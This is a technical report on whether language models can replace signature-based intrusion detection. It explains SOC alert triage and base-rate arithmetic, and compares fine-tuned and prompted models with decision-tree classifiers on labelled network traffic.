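# Language models in place of signature-based intrusion detection: accuracy, failures and use by attackers

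## How signature detection works and where a language model can enter

Intrusion detection means watching a computer system or network for signs that someone is breaking into it or misusing it. An intrusion detection system is software that does this automatically. It records events such as logins, file changes and network connections, and sends an alert when an event may be part of an attack. A team of people, the organisation's security operations centre (SOC), then has to review the alerts.

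The oldest intrusion detection systems still in wide use rely on signatures, which are fixed patterns that describe known attacks. Martin Roesch wrote Snort, the best-known engine for matching these patterns against network traffic, in 1998, and researchers were training neural networks to recognise attacks by 2001, as Feng and Sakurai recount in *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025). Systems that combine rules with learned statistics spread from the mid-2010s. Since about 2023, researchers and security companies have turned to large language models, neural networks that are trained on very large amounts of text and can read and write prose and code.

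Newer detection methods have not replaced signatures. Cisco still maintains Snort and builds it into its firewalls, and many SOCs rely heavily on signature engines, according to Teuwen and Zambon (2025) in *Ruling the Unruly*. The effect of replacing signatures with a language model depends largely on which job the model would take over, and the jobs are easiest to see by following a single rule.

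### One rule, from log to analyst

Scarfone and Mell (2007), in *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, which they wrote for the US standards agency NIST, define a signature as "a pattern that corresponds to a known threat". A readable example is a rule against password guessing:

*If one account has ten failed logins within five minutes, raise an alert.*

The numbers are typical. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques and ways to detect them. For Windows logs, MITRE's *Brute Force Authentication Failures with Multi-Platform Log Correlation* (2025) suggests a threshold of ten to fifteen failures within five to ten minutes, and leaves each organisation to adjust both numbers. MITRE's version also requires a successful login after the failures, because that may mean the attacker has guessed a password and broken in.

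Suppose an employee changes her password and her phone keeps trying the old one. The login server logs each failed attempt with the time, account, device and result, and forwards the entry to the SIEM (security information and event management system). The SIEM collects logs from across the organisation, converts them to a common format, runs rules over them and lets analysts search them. One rule counts the failures for this account and puts an alert in the queue at the tenth failure within five minutes. For network traffic, a sensor running Suricata, an open-source engine like Snort, matches the signatures itself and sends finished alerts to the SIEM.

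An analyst now has to review the alert. SOCs usually divide their staff into tiers, which Habibzadeh, Feizi and Ebrahimi Atani describe in *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025). Tier-1 analysts, often the most junior, do the triage, closing each alert or escalating it. Tier 2 investigates escalated alerts and repairs the damage. Tier 3 handles major incidents and searches for intruders that no alert has revealed, and tier 4 manages the centre. In this case, the tier-1 analyst searches the SIEM, finds that the employee changed her password an hour earlier and that every attempt came from her own phone, and closes the alert. A closed alert may receive no further review, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), so an analyst who closes an alert about a real attack leaves the organisation about where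 it would have been without the alert.

The rule in this story worked as its author intended, correctly detecting ten failures in five minutes. Security staff call this a benign trigger, meaning that the pattern matched correctly but the activity was legitimate. Rule writers know about the problem and sometimes document it. Detection.FYI's public rule *Failed Logins with Different Accounts from Single Source System* (2017) fires when more than three accounts fail to log in from the same machine. Its author lists likely sources of false alarms, including terminal servers and workstations whose users change often.

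### What signatures do well and badly

Matching a signature usually takes little computation. In the simplest case, the engine compares text with a list of known strings, and it gives the same result every time for the same event. Analysts can also check why an alert was raised. In Google's security product, for instance, the alert page identifies the rule that fired, according to Google Cloud's *Manage alerts*, and an analyst who doubts the alert can open the rule and read its condition. Feng and Sakurai attribute the long use of signatures to this transparency and to their stability and maturity in daily use. But they note that matching a very large set of signatures on a fast network requires heavy computation, and an overloaded engine can fall behind or miss events.

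The best-known weakness of signature detection is that it misses attacks nobody has described, because they have no signature. It also misses many variants of known attacks, because they don't match the original's signature. Some attacks leave nothing for a given rule to match. For example, a rule that counts failed logins misses an intruder who logs in at the first attempt with a valid password. Attacks in several stages are hard to detect too, because each stage may look harmless when the engine examines it alone.

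Suricata's rules can now carry information from one connection to the next, and SIEM rules routinely count events over a time window. Scarfone and Mell had earlier described signature engines as unable to remember previous requests, and by that strict standard a rule that counts failed logins would hardly be a signature. Practitioners use "signature" and "rule" loosely for all of these, which is sensible here too. In this report, a signature is any fixed pattern or rule that raises an alert when events match a known sign of attack.

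Upkeep and noise are harder to judge from definitions, so Teuwen and Zambon's study is useful here. It uses a commercial SOC's records for two of its largest customers, an educational institution and an IT company, over 390 days. The SOC drew its rules from public, commercial and in-house sources, updated them daily and suppressed those it judged too noisy. The data covered about 290,000 rule revisions and about 30 million alerts, while the SOC reported 42 incidents. A minority of the rules produced most of the alerts, and the vast majority never fired.

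The 30 million alerts include more than 42 real attacks, because this SOC counts an event as an incident only if at least one step of an attack succeeded. Many of the other alerts came from real attempts that failed. Earlier research that Teuwen and Zambon cite classed about a quarter of alerts as unsuccessful attempts and almost half as benign triggers. Analysts or software still have to sort through all of the alerts.

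The researchers also found that much of the noise came from how people had written particular rules. Rules that did not separate successful attacks from failed ones caused significantly more work, as did rules with no limit on how often they could fire. The SOC could improve noisy rules without changing the engine. Some noise is harder to remove, because rules that match a more general characteristic to catch more variants also created more work. The result of comparing a language model with signatures therefore depends on which rules are used and how well they have been maintained, since a neglected set is easy to beat.

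Anomaly detection instead learns what normal activity looks like, typically over days or weeks, and flags departures from it. *Spike in Failed Logon Events*, from the software company Elastic, addresses the same problem as the rule above. It runs every fifteen minutes and raises an alert when a machine-learning job finds an unusually large number of login failures. Nobody has to decide in advance how many failures are too many, which helps because ten in five minutes might be alarming in a small office but unremarkable at a university.

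Anomaly detection needs no description of an attack, so it can catch attacks nobody has seen before. However, it can also flag harmless activity because it is unusual. Scarfone and Mell give the example of a maintenance job that moves large files once a month. If the job did not run during the training period, it looks like a serious deviation when it does run. If an attacker was already active during training, the detector can learn to treat the attack as normal and miss it later. Analysts also often struggle to work out why an anomaly detector raised a particular alert, whereas the reason for an alert from a simple counting rule is usually clear.

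### Counting hits and misses

Comparing any of these methods takes a few terms. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 events, of which 20 belong to attacks, with these results:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 16 (caught) | 4 (missed attacks) | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 (false alarms) | 931 (rightly ignored) | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

*Recall* is the share of attacks that the detector catches, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The remaining 20% is the false-negative rate. *Precision* is the share of alerts that are real attacks, 16 of 65, or about 25%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless events that raise an alert, 49 of 980, or 5%. The *base rate* is the share of all events that belong to attacks, 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Researchers often combine precision and recall into the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum, here 0.38.

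People confuse precision with the false-positive rate more often than any other pair of measures. The detector in the table wrongly flags only one in twenty harmless events, yet three quarters of its alerts are false because harmless events far outnumber attacks. This imbalance is usually much greater on real networks.

Base rate and recall also depend on the stage at which they are measured. An analyst or model that triages this detector's output sees only the 65 alerts, not the 1,000 events. The base rate at this stage is 16 in 65, which is the detector's precision. If the triager escalates 12 of the 16 real attacks and closes the other four, its recall is 75%. But there were 20 attacks in the original events, so only 60% of them have been escalated. The four that raised no alert are not counted in the triager's recall, and better triage cannot recover them. A recall figure is therefore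 hard to interpret without knowing whether it covers all attacks or only those that raised alerts.

### Four places for a model

In this chain, a language model can detect intrusions, write rules, triage alerts, or gather evidence for an investigation and perhaps act on it.

Only a model that serves as the detector fully replaces signatures. It takes the place of the rule engine and classifies each event or group of events in the traffic or logs as an attack or harmless. Habibzadeh and colleagues describe two families of model that do this differently. An encoder such as BERT turns a log line or network traffic record into a list of numbers, which a small classifier trained on labelled examples then uses to classify the event. A generative model such as GPT or Llama can take the event as text and write a verdict. In the example of the employee's phone, such a model would receive the login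 records themselves and classify them without the threshold of ten or any other rule. It would also have to process every harmless login in the organisation, so speed and cost matter more here than anywhere else in the chain.

A language model can instead write rules for the existing engine to run. Google Cloud's *Use the Detection Engineering Agent* describes a tool that starts from a description of a threat, which a user can take from a published threat report. The tool generates artificial log records that imitate the threat and checks whether any existing rule fires on them. If none does, it drafts a new one. The ordinary engine still does the detecting, with the same speed and repeatability as before, but less time needs to pass between someone describing an attack and a rule existing for it. Because the draft is written out, a reviewer can find mistakes in it before the rule goes live.

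Google Cloud's *Agentic defense with Google Security Operations* advertises not only faster rule maintenance but also rules that help cover a customer "before an exploit hits". That may well happen when a vulnerability has been published but not yet exploited. But the tool needs a description to work from, so it has the same gap as a human rule writer when nobody has described the attack.

In triage, the model makes the decision that a tier-1 analyst would otherwise make. Microsoft sells an agent that starts whenever its Defender security product creates an alert of a supported type. The agent closes alerts it classifies as false alarms, leaves other incidents open for a person, and writes an explanation in either case. The supported types include suspicious emails and, in preview, several dozen cloud alerts and three alerts about user accounts. The email alerts come from employees who report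 a message, but for the other types, another detector must fire first. If an organisation deleted its failed-login rule, a triage model would receive no alerts about failed logins.

A language model can also investigate an alert by looking for evidence that the alert does not contain. To do this, it works as an agent, which means it can call tools such as log searches over several steps. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes one such procedure. By default, the agent waits five minutes after an alert so that late log entries can arrive. It then makes a first assessment and stops if the risk looks low. Otherwise, it checks addresses and files against Google's threat intelligence (data on known attackers and their tools), looks up when the organisation first and last saw them, and reconstructs which program started which. It then plans further searches based on what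 it has found. An investigation takes about a minute on average and twenty minutes at most.

As the product's name suggests, vendors tend to sell triage and investigation together, and the line between them is blurred. The distinction still matters because a model given only the text "ten failed logins, one account" can do little more than guess from its training, while an agent that can search the SIEM might find the password change.

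Acting on the result can mean closing an alert, locking an account or cutting a machine off from the network. Google's design pairs agents with playbooks, which are preset sequences of response steps, and the company says analysts keep control of critical actions. Research prototypes often have weaker safeguards. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers and concluded that researchers can build agents that act but have not yet built ones with limited authority or auditable behaviour.

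*A Taxonomy of Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems For Cybersecurity* (Quaye, Dawson and Hoxha, 2026) rightly treats a system's role and its autonomy as separate dimensions. Two models can both do triage, but if one recommends a verdict and the other closes alerts on its own, only the second can dismiss a real attack before a human has seen it.

### The rules underneath

Products that promise to automate the SOC mostly triage and investigate alerts. Google Cloud states that alerts from detection rules need review by a human or an agent, and customers can choose by rule which alerts its agent investigates. In its marketplace listing, Microsoft lists alerts generated in Defender as the input to its triage agent. Alert names such as "Unusual access to bash history file" suggest that some of these come from anomaly detection rather than from signatures in the narrow sense. In both cases,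 the language model analyzes only activity that a conventional detector has already flagged.

Academic tests of triage have the same structure. Tsegai and colleagues built a test environment called ALERT-BENCH by replaying recorded activity from a company-like network through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. Wazuh's rules and Suricata generated the alerts. Each model received one alert at a time and had to search the SIEM for any other information it needed. Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 were related to attacks. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of those 225, so switching them off would have removed about 98% of the attack alerts before they reached a model.

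Some products run without first receiving an alert. Google's threat-hunting agent, which SiliconANGLE (2026) reported as entering preview in April together with the rule-writing agent, searches for suspicious behaviour that existing defences have missed. A Microsoft agent looks for anomalies and hidden risks in up to about 100 megabytes of security data. These agents come closer to doing detection itself. But because of that size limit, Microsoft's agent reads only a selected portion of the records, and another system has to monitor the continuous stream.

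The idea that language models work on top of rules fits commercial products better than published prototypes. Among the 100 papers that Nie and colleagues reviewed, 22% concern the analysis of logs or traffic and only 2% the triage of alerts. The 22% is not a count of replacement detectors, because an agent can also analyse logs long after another system has raised the alarm. Clouseau, one of the reviewed systems, traces an attack back to its origin through the system logs, but it must be given a single point of interest to start from.

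## What arithmetic says about false alarms, speed and cost

Attacks make up a tiny share of the events on most networks, and this limits what any detector can achieve, whether it matches signatures or runs a language model. In 2000, Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out the limit with Bayes' theorem, the rule for calculating how likely a cause is once its sign has appeared. Here the sign is an alert and the cause is an attack, so the theorem gives the detector's precision:

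*precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ [(base rate × recall) + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]*

The numerator is the share of all events that belong to attacks and raise an alert. The last term is the share that are harmless but still raise an alert, which almost equals the false-positive rate because nearly all events are harmless. If one event in 100,000 belongs to an attack and the detector wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, false alarms outnumber true alerts by about a hundred to one, even if the detector catches every attack.

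The base-rate fallacy in the title of Axelsson's paper is the tendency to overlook how rare something is when judging what a positive result means. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

Axelsson imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions that each affect ten records. Even a detector that caught everything would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be real. If recall fell to 70% at the same false-positive rate, precision would fall only to 58%. The false-positive rate matters far more than recall here, and Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits a detector's performance.

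Two of Axelsson's assumptions are open to question, though the formula is not in dispute. First, he assumed that a security officer would tolerate a precision no lower than about 50%. Nobody had tested this for intrusion detection, so he relied on research about operators of power stations and factories, which suggested that people would not tolerate even 50%. Second, he assumed that every intrusion leaves the same small number of traces. An intruder who uses a stolen account for weeks leaves many more, and a detector that combines them has a better chance of catching the intruder than one that judges each record alone. Axelsson acknowledged this for anomaly detection and left open whether future systems could meet his standard.

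### Adding a triage model

Suppose an organisation records 1,000,000 events a day, including 10 that are each from a different attack. Its detector has a recall of 0.99 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A language model then triages the alerts, closing 90% of the false alarms and 30% of the real alerts. Canale (2026) found similar closure rates in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, when models judged every alert in a simulated company.

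| Per day | Detector alone | With triage model |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks in the queue | 9.9 | 6.9 |
| False alarms in the queue | 1,000 | 100 |
| Precision | 1.0% | 6.5% |
| Recall | 0.99 | 0.69 |

The model removes 90% of the work, but more than 90% of the remaining alerts are still false, and three more attacks a day go unnoticed. If it still closed 30% of real alerts, it would have to close 99.3% of false alarms to reach 50% precision.

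Whether this is an improvement depends on what the analysts would have done without the model. If they would have reviewed all 1,010 alerts properly, using the model makes them miss three attacks a day. But at ten minutes each, 1,010 reviews take 168 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts. A team that can manage only 100 reviews a day and picks alerts at random finds about one attack. If the model triages the alerts first, the team finds between six and seven with the same number of reviews. Real teams don't pick at random, so the true gain is smaller, and the fair comparison is with the ranking they already use.

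It is also fair to compare the model with a stricter detector. If the organisation could cut the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% by rewriting its noisiest rules, it would also have about 100 false alarms a day. If the rewritten rules still caught more than 69% of attacks, rewriting them would be better than adding the model. Teuwen and Zambon repeat earlier researchers' criticism that applying machine learning to finished alerts is an "end of pipe" solution, and that criticism is reasonable in this example.

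### Why accuracy says little

Accuracy is the share of all events that a detector classifies correctly. The detector in the example is 99.9% accurate, and adding the triage model raises this to 99.99%. Software that never raised an alert would be more accurate than either, at 99.999%, because it would misclassify only the ten attack events.

Precision and the F1 score avoid this problem, but both depend on the proportion of attacks in the test data. The same detector would have a precision of 99.9% and an F1 score of 0.99 on data that were half attacks, compared with 1% and 0.02 on the organisation's own traffic. Recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on this proportion, so a reader who has both can recalculate precision for any base rate.

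A false-positive rate, however, is ambiguous without a unit. Axelsson grouped his million daily records into 100,000 events of ten records each. One false alarm per 1,000 therefore means 100 a day if the rate is per event, but 1,000 a day if it is per record.

### When to close an alert

Triage comes down to a choice between two costs. Let *p* be the probability that an alert belongs to a real attack, *R* the cost of reviewing it and *M* the cost of missing an attack. Sending the alert to an analyst costs *R* whether or not it is real. Closing it costs nothing if it is harmless and *M* if it is real, so the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Closing is therefore the cheaper choice when

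*p < R ÷ M*

If a review costs $10 and a missed attack costs $100,000, an organisation should close an alert without review only when the chance of an attack is below 1 in 10,000. Before triage, the average alert in the example has about a 1 in 100 chance of being an attack, so closing alerts without good evidence would be a mistake. The model closes 900 false alarms and three real attacks, or about one attack in every 300 closures. If analysts could otherwise have reviewed every alert, these closures save money only where a missed attack costs less than about 300 reviews, or $3,000. Some unwanted emails may cost less than that, but a break-in to a customer database hardly would.

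This calculation assumes that the analyst always recognises a real attack. If analysts catch only half of the attacks they review, a review is worth half as much and the threshold doubles. The calculation also assumes that someone is always free to do the review. Most teams have an alert budget, the number of false alarms they have time to review each day, and once they have used it up, each further review displaces another. The sensible policy is then to rank alerts by *p* and review the highest first. An overloaded team may be right to close an alert with a 1% chance of being an attack, but that is also a sign that hiring another analyst or fixing a noisy rule would save more than it costs.

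There is also an option between closing an alarm and escalating it, which is to wait or gather more information. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma: acting on every alarm is expensive when attackers are rare, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies, which govern when to respond to a signal. An agent that searches the logs before deciding also gathers information, which is worthwhile if the search costs little and can move *p* across the threshold.

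Developers can set the threshold badly without noticing. Canale trained a small triage model with rewards: one point for closing a false alarm, none for sending it to review, minus one for closing a real attack and half a point for sending that to review. The expected reward is 1 − 2*p* for closing and 0.5*p* for review, so closing has the higher expected reward whenever *p* is below 0.4. In the formula above, this equates one missed attack with only two and a half reviews. Canale suspects that this incentive is partly why the training made the model close more attacks of unfamiliar types.

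Using the threshold also requires a reliable value of *p*, and the confidence a language model outputs may not provide one. Canale's fine-tuned models output a confidence of 0.9 with every answer because every training example contained that number.

### What "99% false positives" measures

Real alert queues can be even more lopsided than the example. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied network alerts from the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Between December 2020 and July 2022, the centre's monitoring tool raised 14.4 million alerts, of which 1,114, or about 1 in 13,000, belonged to successful attacks. Most of the others were benign triggers or failed attempts. Automatic blocking dealt with 45% of alerts, leaving nearly 14,000 a day for a team of nine.

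Even the 1,114 attack alerts overstate the number of chances to catch an intruder, because apparently almost all of them came from one attack. In November 2021, someone broke into a database server that had an account with no password, and used it to scan other machines. That attack set off 1,101 alerts. A triage model could therefore escalate 99% of the attack alerts in this dataset and still miss every other attack. Counting attacks rather than alerts avoids this problem. Even perfect triage of the network alerts would have missed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the wider four-year dataset, because those alerts could not have revealed them. The researchers had no access to the centre's alerts from individual machines, which may have caught some of the four.

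The best-known figure for false alarms, 99%, is one experienced analyst's estimate and not a measurement. It comes from *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), which surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. The analyst, an interviewee who led a team's analysis work at a British company that monitors other firms' networks, was describing the alarms there. Fourteen of the 20 survey respondents agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. Their answers on how many alerts were real varied widely. One respondent said that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

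The figure is also the share of alarms that were false (one minus precision), not the share of harmless events that raised an alarm (the false-positive rate). The study attributes most of these "false positives" to benign triggers. One interviewee described signatures that correctly identified outdated versions of Java at companies that had many of them and had decided to accept them. Other alarms were mistakes, such as those from a rule for detecting database attacks that fired whenever a customer sold a certain kind of table, because the product's name matched a database command.

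Later papers sometimes omit these distinctions. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), which presents a team of language-model agents for triage, cites Alahmadi's study as evidence that empirical studies find "false-positive rates approaching 99%". A few lines later, it cites industry reports that put false positives at 40–45% of alerts. Both numbers could be right for the organisations concerned, particularly if some count benign triggers as false and others don't.

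The distinction matters for language models because the two problems have different remedies. Rewriting the rule about tables can fix it, but handling a benign trigger requires knowledge of the organisation, which a model has to be able to look up.

### Older objections to machine learning

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why researchers had published so many learning-based intrusion detectors but organisations used so few. They focused mainly on network anomaly detection, and thought machine learning could work there if researchers kept the task narrow and understood what the system was doing. Their objections are still a good test for language models.

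Machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at finding something new, although finding new attacks was supposed to be its advantage. Language models partly overcome this weakness because they were trained on descriptions of many attacks and may recognise one that is new to a particular network. Experiments are needed to determine whether they recognise attacks unlike anything in their training.

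Sommer and Paxson also noted that labelled training data is scarce because organisations rarely share records of attacks. A general-purpose model needs few or no labelled examples from the network it protects, which is a considerable practical advantage.

They also found a "semantic gap": an anomaly detector flags unusual activity but doesn't identify what it means or whether it breaks the organisation's rules. Language models help most here, because they can explain an alert in words and look up the relevant policy. An explanation can be fluent but wrong, so the analyst still has to check it against the logs.

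Normal traffic is harder to judge because it varies so much. A bulk transfer that is routine at one company may be theft at another. General training isn't enough to distinguish the two, so a model needs local records, as an anomaly detector does.

Language models do little to make errors less harmful. Sommer and Paxson contrasted intrusion detection with product recommendations, where a bad suggestion does a shop almost no harm. A false alarm takes an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage, and the base rate makes both harder to avoid. The remaining objection, that sound evaluation is difficult, has probably become stronger. Public test data may have been in a model's training text, so a good score can reflect memorization. Attackers also adapt, and they can write some of the text that a model reads in the logs.

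### Speed and cost

How much time and money a model needs depends on where it is used in the detection process. Canale measured both in a simulated company of 200 people, modelled on what Google has published about its infrastructure. Matching signatures took about one microsecond per event on one processor core. Two of Google's Gemini models took 0.9 to 6.1 seconds per alert, and each call cost $0.0008 to $0.009 at list prices.

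The simulated company produced 422,509 events a day. Conventional detectors reduced these to 4,732 signals, and other software combined the signals into 85 alerts for the model. At the measured prices, 85 calls cost 7 to 77 cents a day. One call for every event would cost about $340 to $3,800 a day and keep 4 to 30 calls running at all times.

A rich company with 200 employees might be able to afford that, but the cost grows with the number of events. According to Canale, a very large provider handles millions of events a second. At one million a second, signature matching would need about one processor core, based on the simulation's measurements. Separate calls to the models would cost roughly $70 million to $780 million a day.

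These figures are higher than the most sensible design would cost. Each of Canale's calls could include up to 25 events and background on the people and machines involved, so a call about one bare event would be cheaper. Putting 25 events in each call at the same price per call would cut the bill to between $3 million and $31 million a day, which is still too expensive. Smaller models are faster, but one with four billion parameters still took 0.26 to 0.66 seconds to answer on a dedicated graphics processor.

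Speed matters much less in triage, because the model call delays only the alert in question and a person would take minutes. Wei and colleagues report a median of 28 seconds per alert for a single model without tools, 45 seconds for one with tools and 152 seconds for their team of agents. At 152 seconds each, two teams running in parallel could handle the 1,010 daily alerts in the worked example. The main expense would be the three attacks the model would wrongly close each day. At Canale's prices, one call for each alert would cost between $1 and $9 a day in total, less than a single $10 review.

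At present prices and speeds, a large organisation cannot practically replace signatures by running a large generative model on every event. Other software still has to choose what the model reads. Small specialised classifiers, and large models at sites with few events, could still serve as detectors if they raise few enough false alarms. If a site has a million events a day and can tolerate ten false alarms, the false-positive rate can be at most 1 in 100,000. To show that with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 300,000 independent harmless events without one false alarm. A test with no false alarms on 10,000 harmless events would still be compatible with a rate of 3 in 10,000, or 300 false alarms a day.

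## Tests on labelled traffic where the model is the detector

Small language models run fast enough to read every event on a modest network. They could replace signatures there only if they can tell attacks from harmless traffic well enough. Researchers usually test this on labelled traffic, recordings in which someone has marked each connection as harmless or as part of a particular attack. The model classifies connections that were not in its training data, and the researchers count its errors.

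Few of these tests include a signature engine. The more useful comparison is with methods based on decision trees, which run on an ordinary processor. If a language model can't classify traffic better than they do, there is little reason to pay for one as a detector. A decision tree classifies an event through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the connection lasted less than a second. A random forest combines the classifications of many trees. XGBoost, a widely used program, adds trees one at a time so that each corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones.

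### From a connection to a line of text

Most tests use flows rather than packets. A flow is a summary of one connection, including how long it lasted, how much data each side sent and how it ended. Because so much traffic is encrypted, a detector often has little else to analyse.

*Evaluating large language models effectiveness for flow-based intrusion detection* (Mehavilla, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) uses files from CIC IoT 2023, a public recording of traffic from 105 internet-connected devices such as cameras and smart speakers. The files contain harmless traffic and three kinds of attack: floods that overwhelm a target, traffic from the Mirai botnet, and scans that look for ways in.

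Zeek, an open-source traffic analyser, turned the packets into flows. The researchers deleted the timestamps, addresses and ports, so that a model could not simply memorise which machines had attacked and when. They also dropped flows in which the recording had lost more than 1% of the data. For the language models, they then wrote the remaining 15 fields in a row, separated by spaces. One record begins:

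*tcp - 0.398803 0 0 REJ T T 0 Sr*

The line records that one machine tried to connect to another on the same local network. The other refused after 0.4 seconds, and neither sent any content. The rest of the line gives packet and byte counts. The decision trees received the same record with codes in place of words such as "tcp".

The last step was fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples of the task, here 10,000 or 50,000 labelled flows of each kind. Each model then classified new flows, either as one of the four kinds or as harmless or malicious.

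The example also shows that one flow can contain too little information to identify a scan. A refused connection may be part of a scan, or it may come from a camera trying an address that has changed. The best tree method and the best language model in the study both had the most trouble telling scans from harmless traffic.

Prompting uses a general-purpose model without further training. The researcher writes an instruction, adds the flow as text and asks the model to classify it, so the model has to rely on what it has already learned about how attacks appear in numeric flow data.

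### Fine-tuned models against decision trees

Mehavilla and colleagues obtained these results after training on 10,000 flows of each kind. The speeds are for the harmless-or-malicious task.

| Method | F1, harmless or malicious | F1, four kinds | Flows per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.967 | 0.963 | 1,580,000 |
| Random forest | 0.958 | 0.954 | 99,000 |
| Single decision tree | 0.955 | 0.951 | 6,250,000 |
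| Simple neural network | 0.956 | 0.790 | 201,000 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 0.965 | 0.960 | 158 |
| GPT-2 | 0.962 | 0.960 | 229 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.946 | 0.942 | 105 |

XGBoost performed best, and still did with 50,000 flows of each kind. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo beat a single decision tree by at most one percentage point. LLaMA, by far the largest of the three language models, did worse than the single tree. The researchers ran each model only once, so differences of a few thousandths may be chance, but these results don't justify using a language model, which runs 10,000 times more slowly.

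These models may be fast enough for some networks. They ran on a consumer graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory, where LLaMA processed 105 flows per second, or about nine million a day. False alarms are a bigger obstacle than speed. XGBoost wrongly flagged about 1.7% of harmless flows and GPT-Neo 2.6%, which would mean 17,000 and 26,000 false alarms per million harmless flows. XGBoost also missed 3.3% of the malicious flows, and GPT-Neo missed 3.8%.

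GPT-2 trained from random starting weights, with no earlier training on ordinary text, had an F1 score of 0.958 on the harmless-or-malicious task, only slightly below the pretrained version's 0.962. What a model has learned about attacks from the web is evidently of little use when its input is a row of packet counts.

*Lightweight LLMs for Network Attack Detection in IoT Networks* (Sudasinghe, Liyanage and Pussewalage, 2026) used the same dataset for a harder task, with 23 types of attack plus harmless traffic. The best language model, also LLaMA-3.2-1B, had an F1 score of 0.712, against 0.716 for a random forest. The forest took 0.025 seconds and LLaMA nearly four minutes. The paper calls the two methods comparable, which is fair for the F1 scores, but LLaMA recognised only 48 of the 100 harmless flows in the test and classified the other 52 as attacks, which is too many false alarms for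 a usable detector.

### Where language models did better

Language models had their best result against conventional machine learning in an earlier study, *A Systematic Comparison of Large Language Models Performance for Intrusion Detection* (Bui, Boffa and colleagues, 2024). The team, mostly at Huawei, used private data from firewalls in real use. Their models read payloads, the content that packets carry, and sorted events into five levels of severity, from successful attack to false alarm and other traffic.

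They fine-tuned BERT, a 110-million-parameter model, and compared it with the best of more than 50 conventional set-ups, including random forests and boosted trees. The score was the share of events classified correctly, averaged over the five levels. When the models were trained on events up to 21 August 2023 and tested on later ones, BERT scored 0.87 from payloads alone and the best conventional method scored 0.79. With addresses and ports added, the scores were 0.92 and 0.88.

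These results probably differ from those of the later flow studies because the input differs. A payload can contain commands, web addresses and other readable text, in which word order matters. The conventional methods worked from word frequencies and lost that order. A flow record consists mostly of numbers, which suit decision trees. On a smaller sample, the seven-billion-parameter Mistral did no better than BERT, so size did not help here either.

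Even so, the test did not show whether BERT could replace signatures, because every event in the data had already triggered a firewall rule. BERT was never tested on ordinary traffic or on attacks that the rules had missed. When the researchers also gave BERT the firewall's name for each event, its score rose from 0.92 to 0.98, so the rules contained information that BERT could not recover from the traffic.

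### Prompting a general model

Bui and colleagues also prompted GPT-4 with 100 payloads, 20 from each of five severity levels. GPT-4 classified 45% correctly and GPT-3.5 classified 27% correctly, compared with 20% for random guessing. Both models often labelled failed attacks and false alarms as successful attacks.

Rehman, Shah and colleagues tried to make prompting work on UNSW-NB15, a public dataset from the University of New South Wales, in *From Flows to Words* (October 2025). They turned each flow into a short description with rounded numbers and put warnings above it. Fixed rules produced the warnings, for example when one side had sent far more than the other or when packets had come in a fast burst. The model had to return a verdict and a probability of attack in a fixed format. In some runs, the researchers used a small separate sample to choose the probability at which a flow would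 count as an attack.

Without the warnings and examples, the models often gave the same answer for every flow. The best result came from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model given the warnings and tested on 200 flows. It caught 87 of 102 attacks but flagged 28 of 98 harmless flows, for an F1 score of 0.80. XGBoost, trained on the dataset's official training file and tested on its full test file of 82,332 flows, scored 0.95.

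Results were worse on larger samples. A Qwen model of the same size classified about half of 2,000 flows correctly, no better than chance. After the researchers used 300 of those flows to choose a new threshold, the model caught all 849 attacks among the other 1,700 but also flagged 750 of the 851 harmless flows. Its F1 score was 0.69, compared with 0.67 for a program that flags every flow.

The warnings are fixed rules about suspicious traffic, which the researchers based partly on the dataset's statistics. The only prompted models that performed tolerably therefore relied on something close to signatures.

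These were small models, and larger ones may do better, though a very small test from March 2025 offers little support for that. *Payload-Aware Intrusion Detection with CMAE and Large Language Models* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2025) tested six models on one payload from each of six classes in CIC-IDS2017, another public dataset. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with two right answers each. Six payloads are far too few to rank models, and the task was partly unfair because the models saw only the payload, and one request from a flood can look exactly like an ordinary visit to a website. All of these prompted models are also well behind those available in late 2026, so the results are better evidence of the lack of context in single flows and payloads than of what current models could do.

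### A rule engine combined with GPT-2

Running a language model alongside a rule engine could be better than running either alone if they catch different attacks. Al-Hammouri, Otoum and colleagues (2025) combined signatures, anomaly detection and GPT-2 on the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset in *Hybrid LLM-Enhanced Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Threats in IoT Networks*. Their system flags an event if any of the three does.

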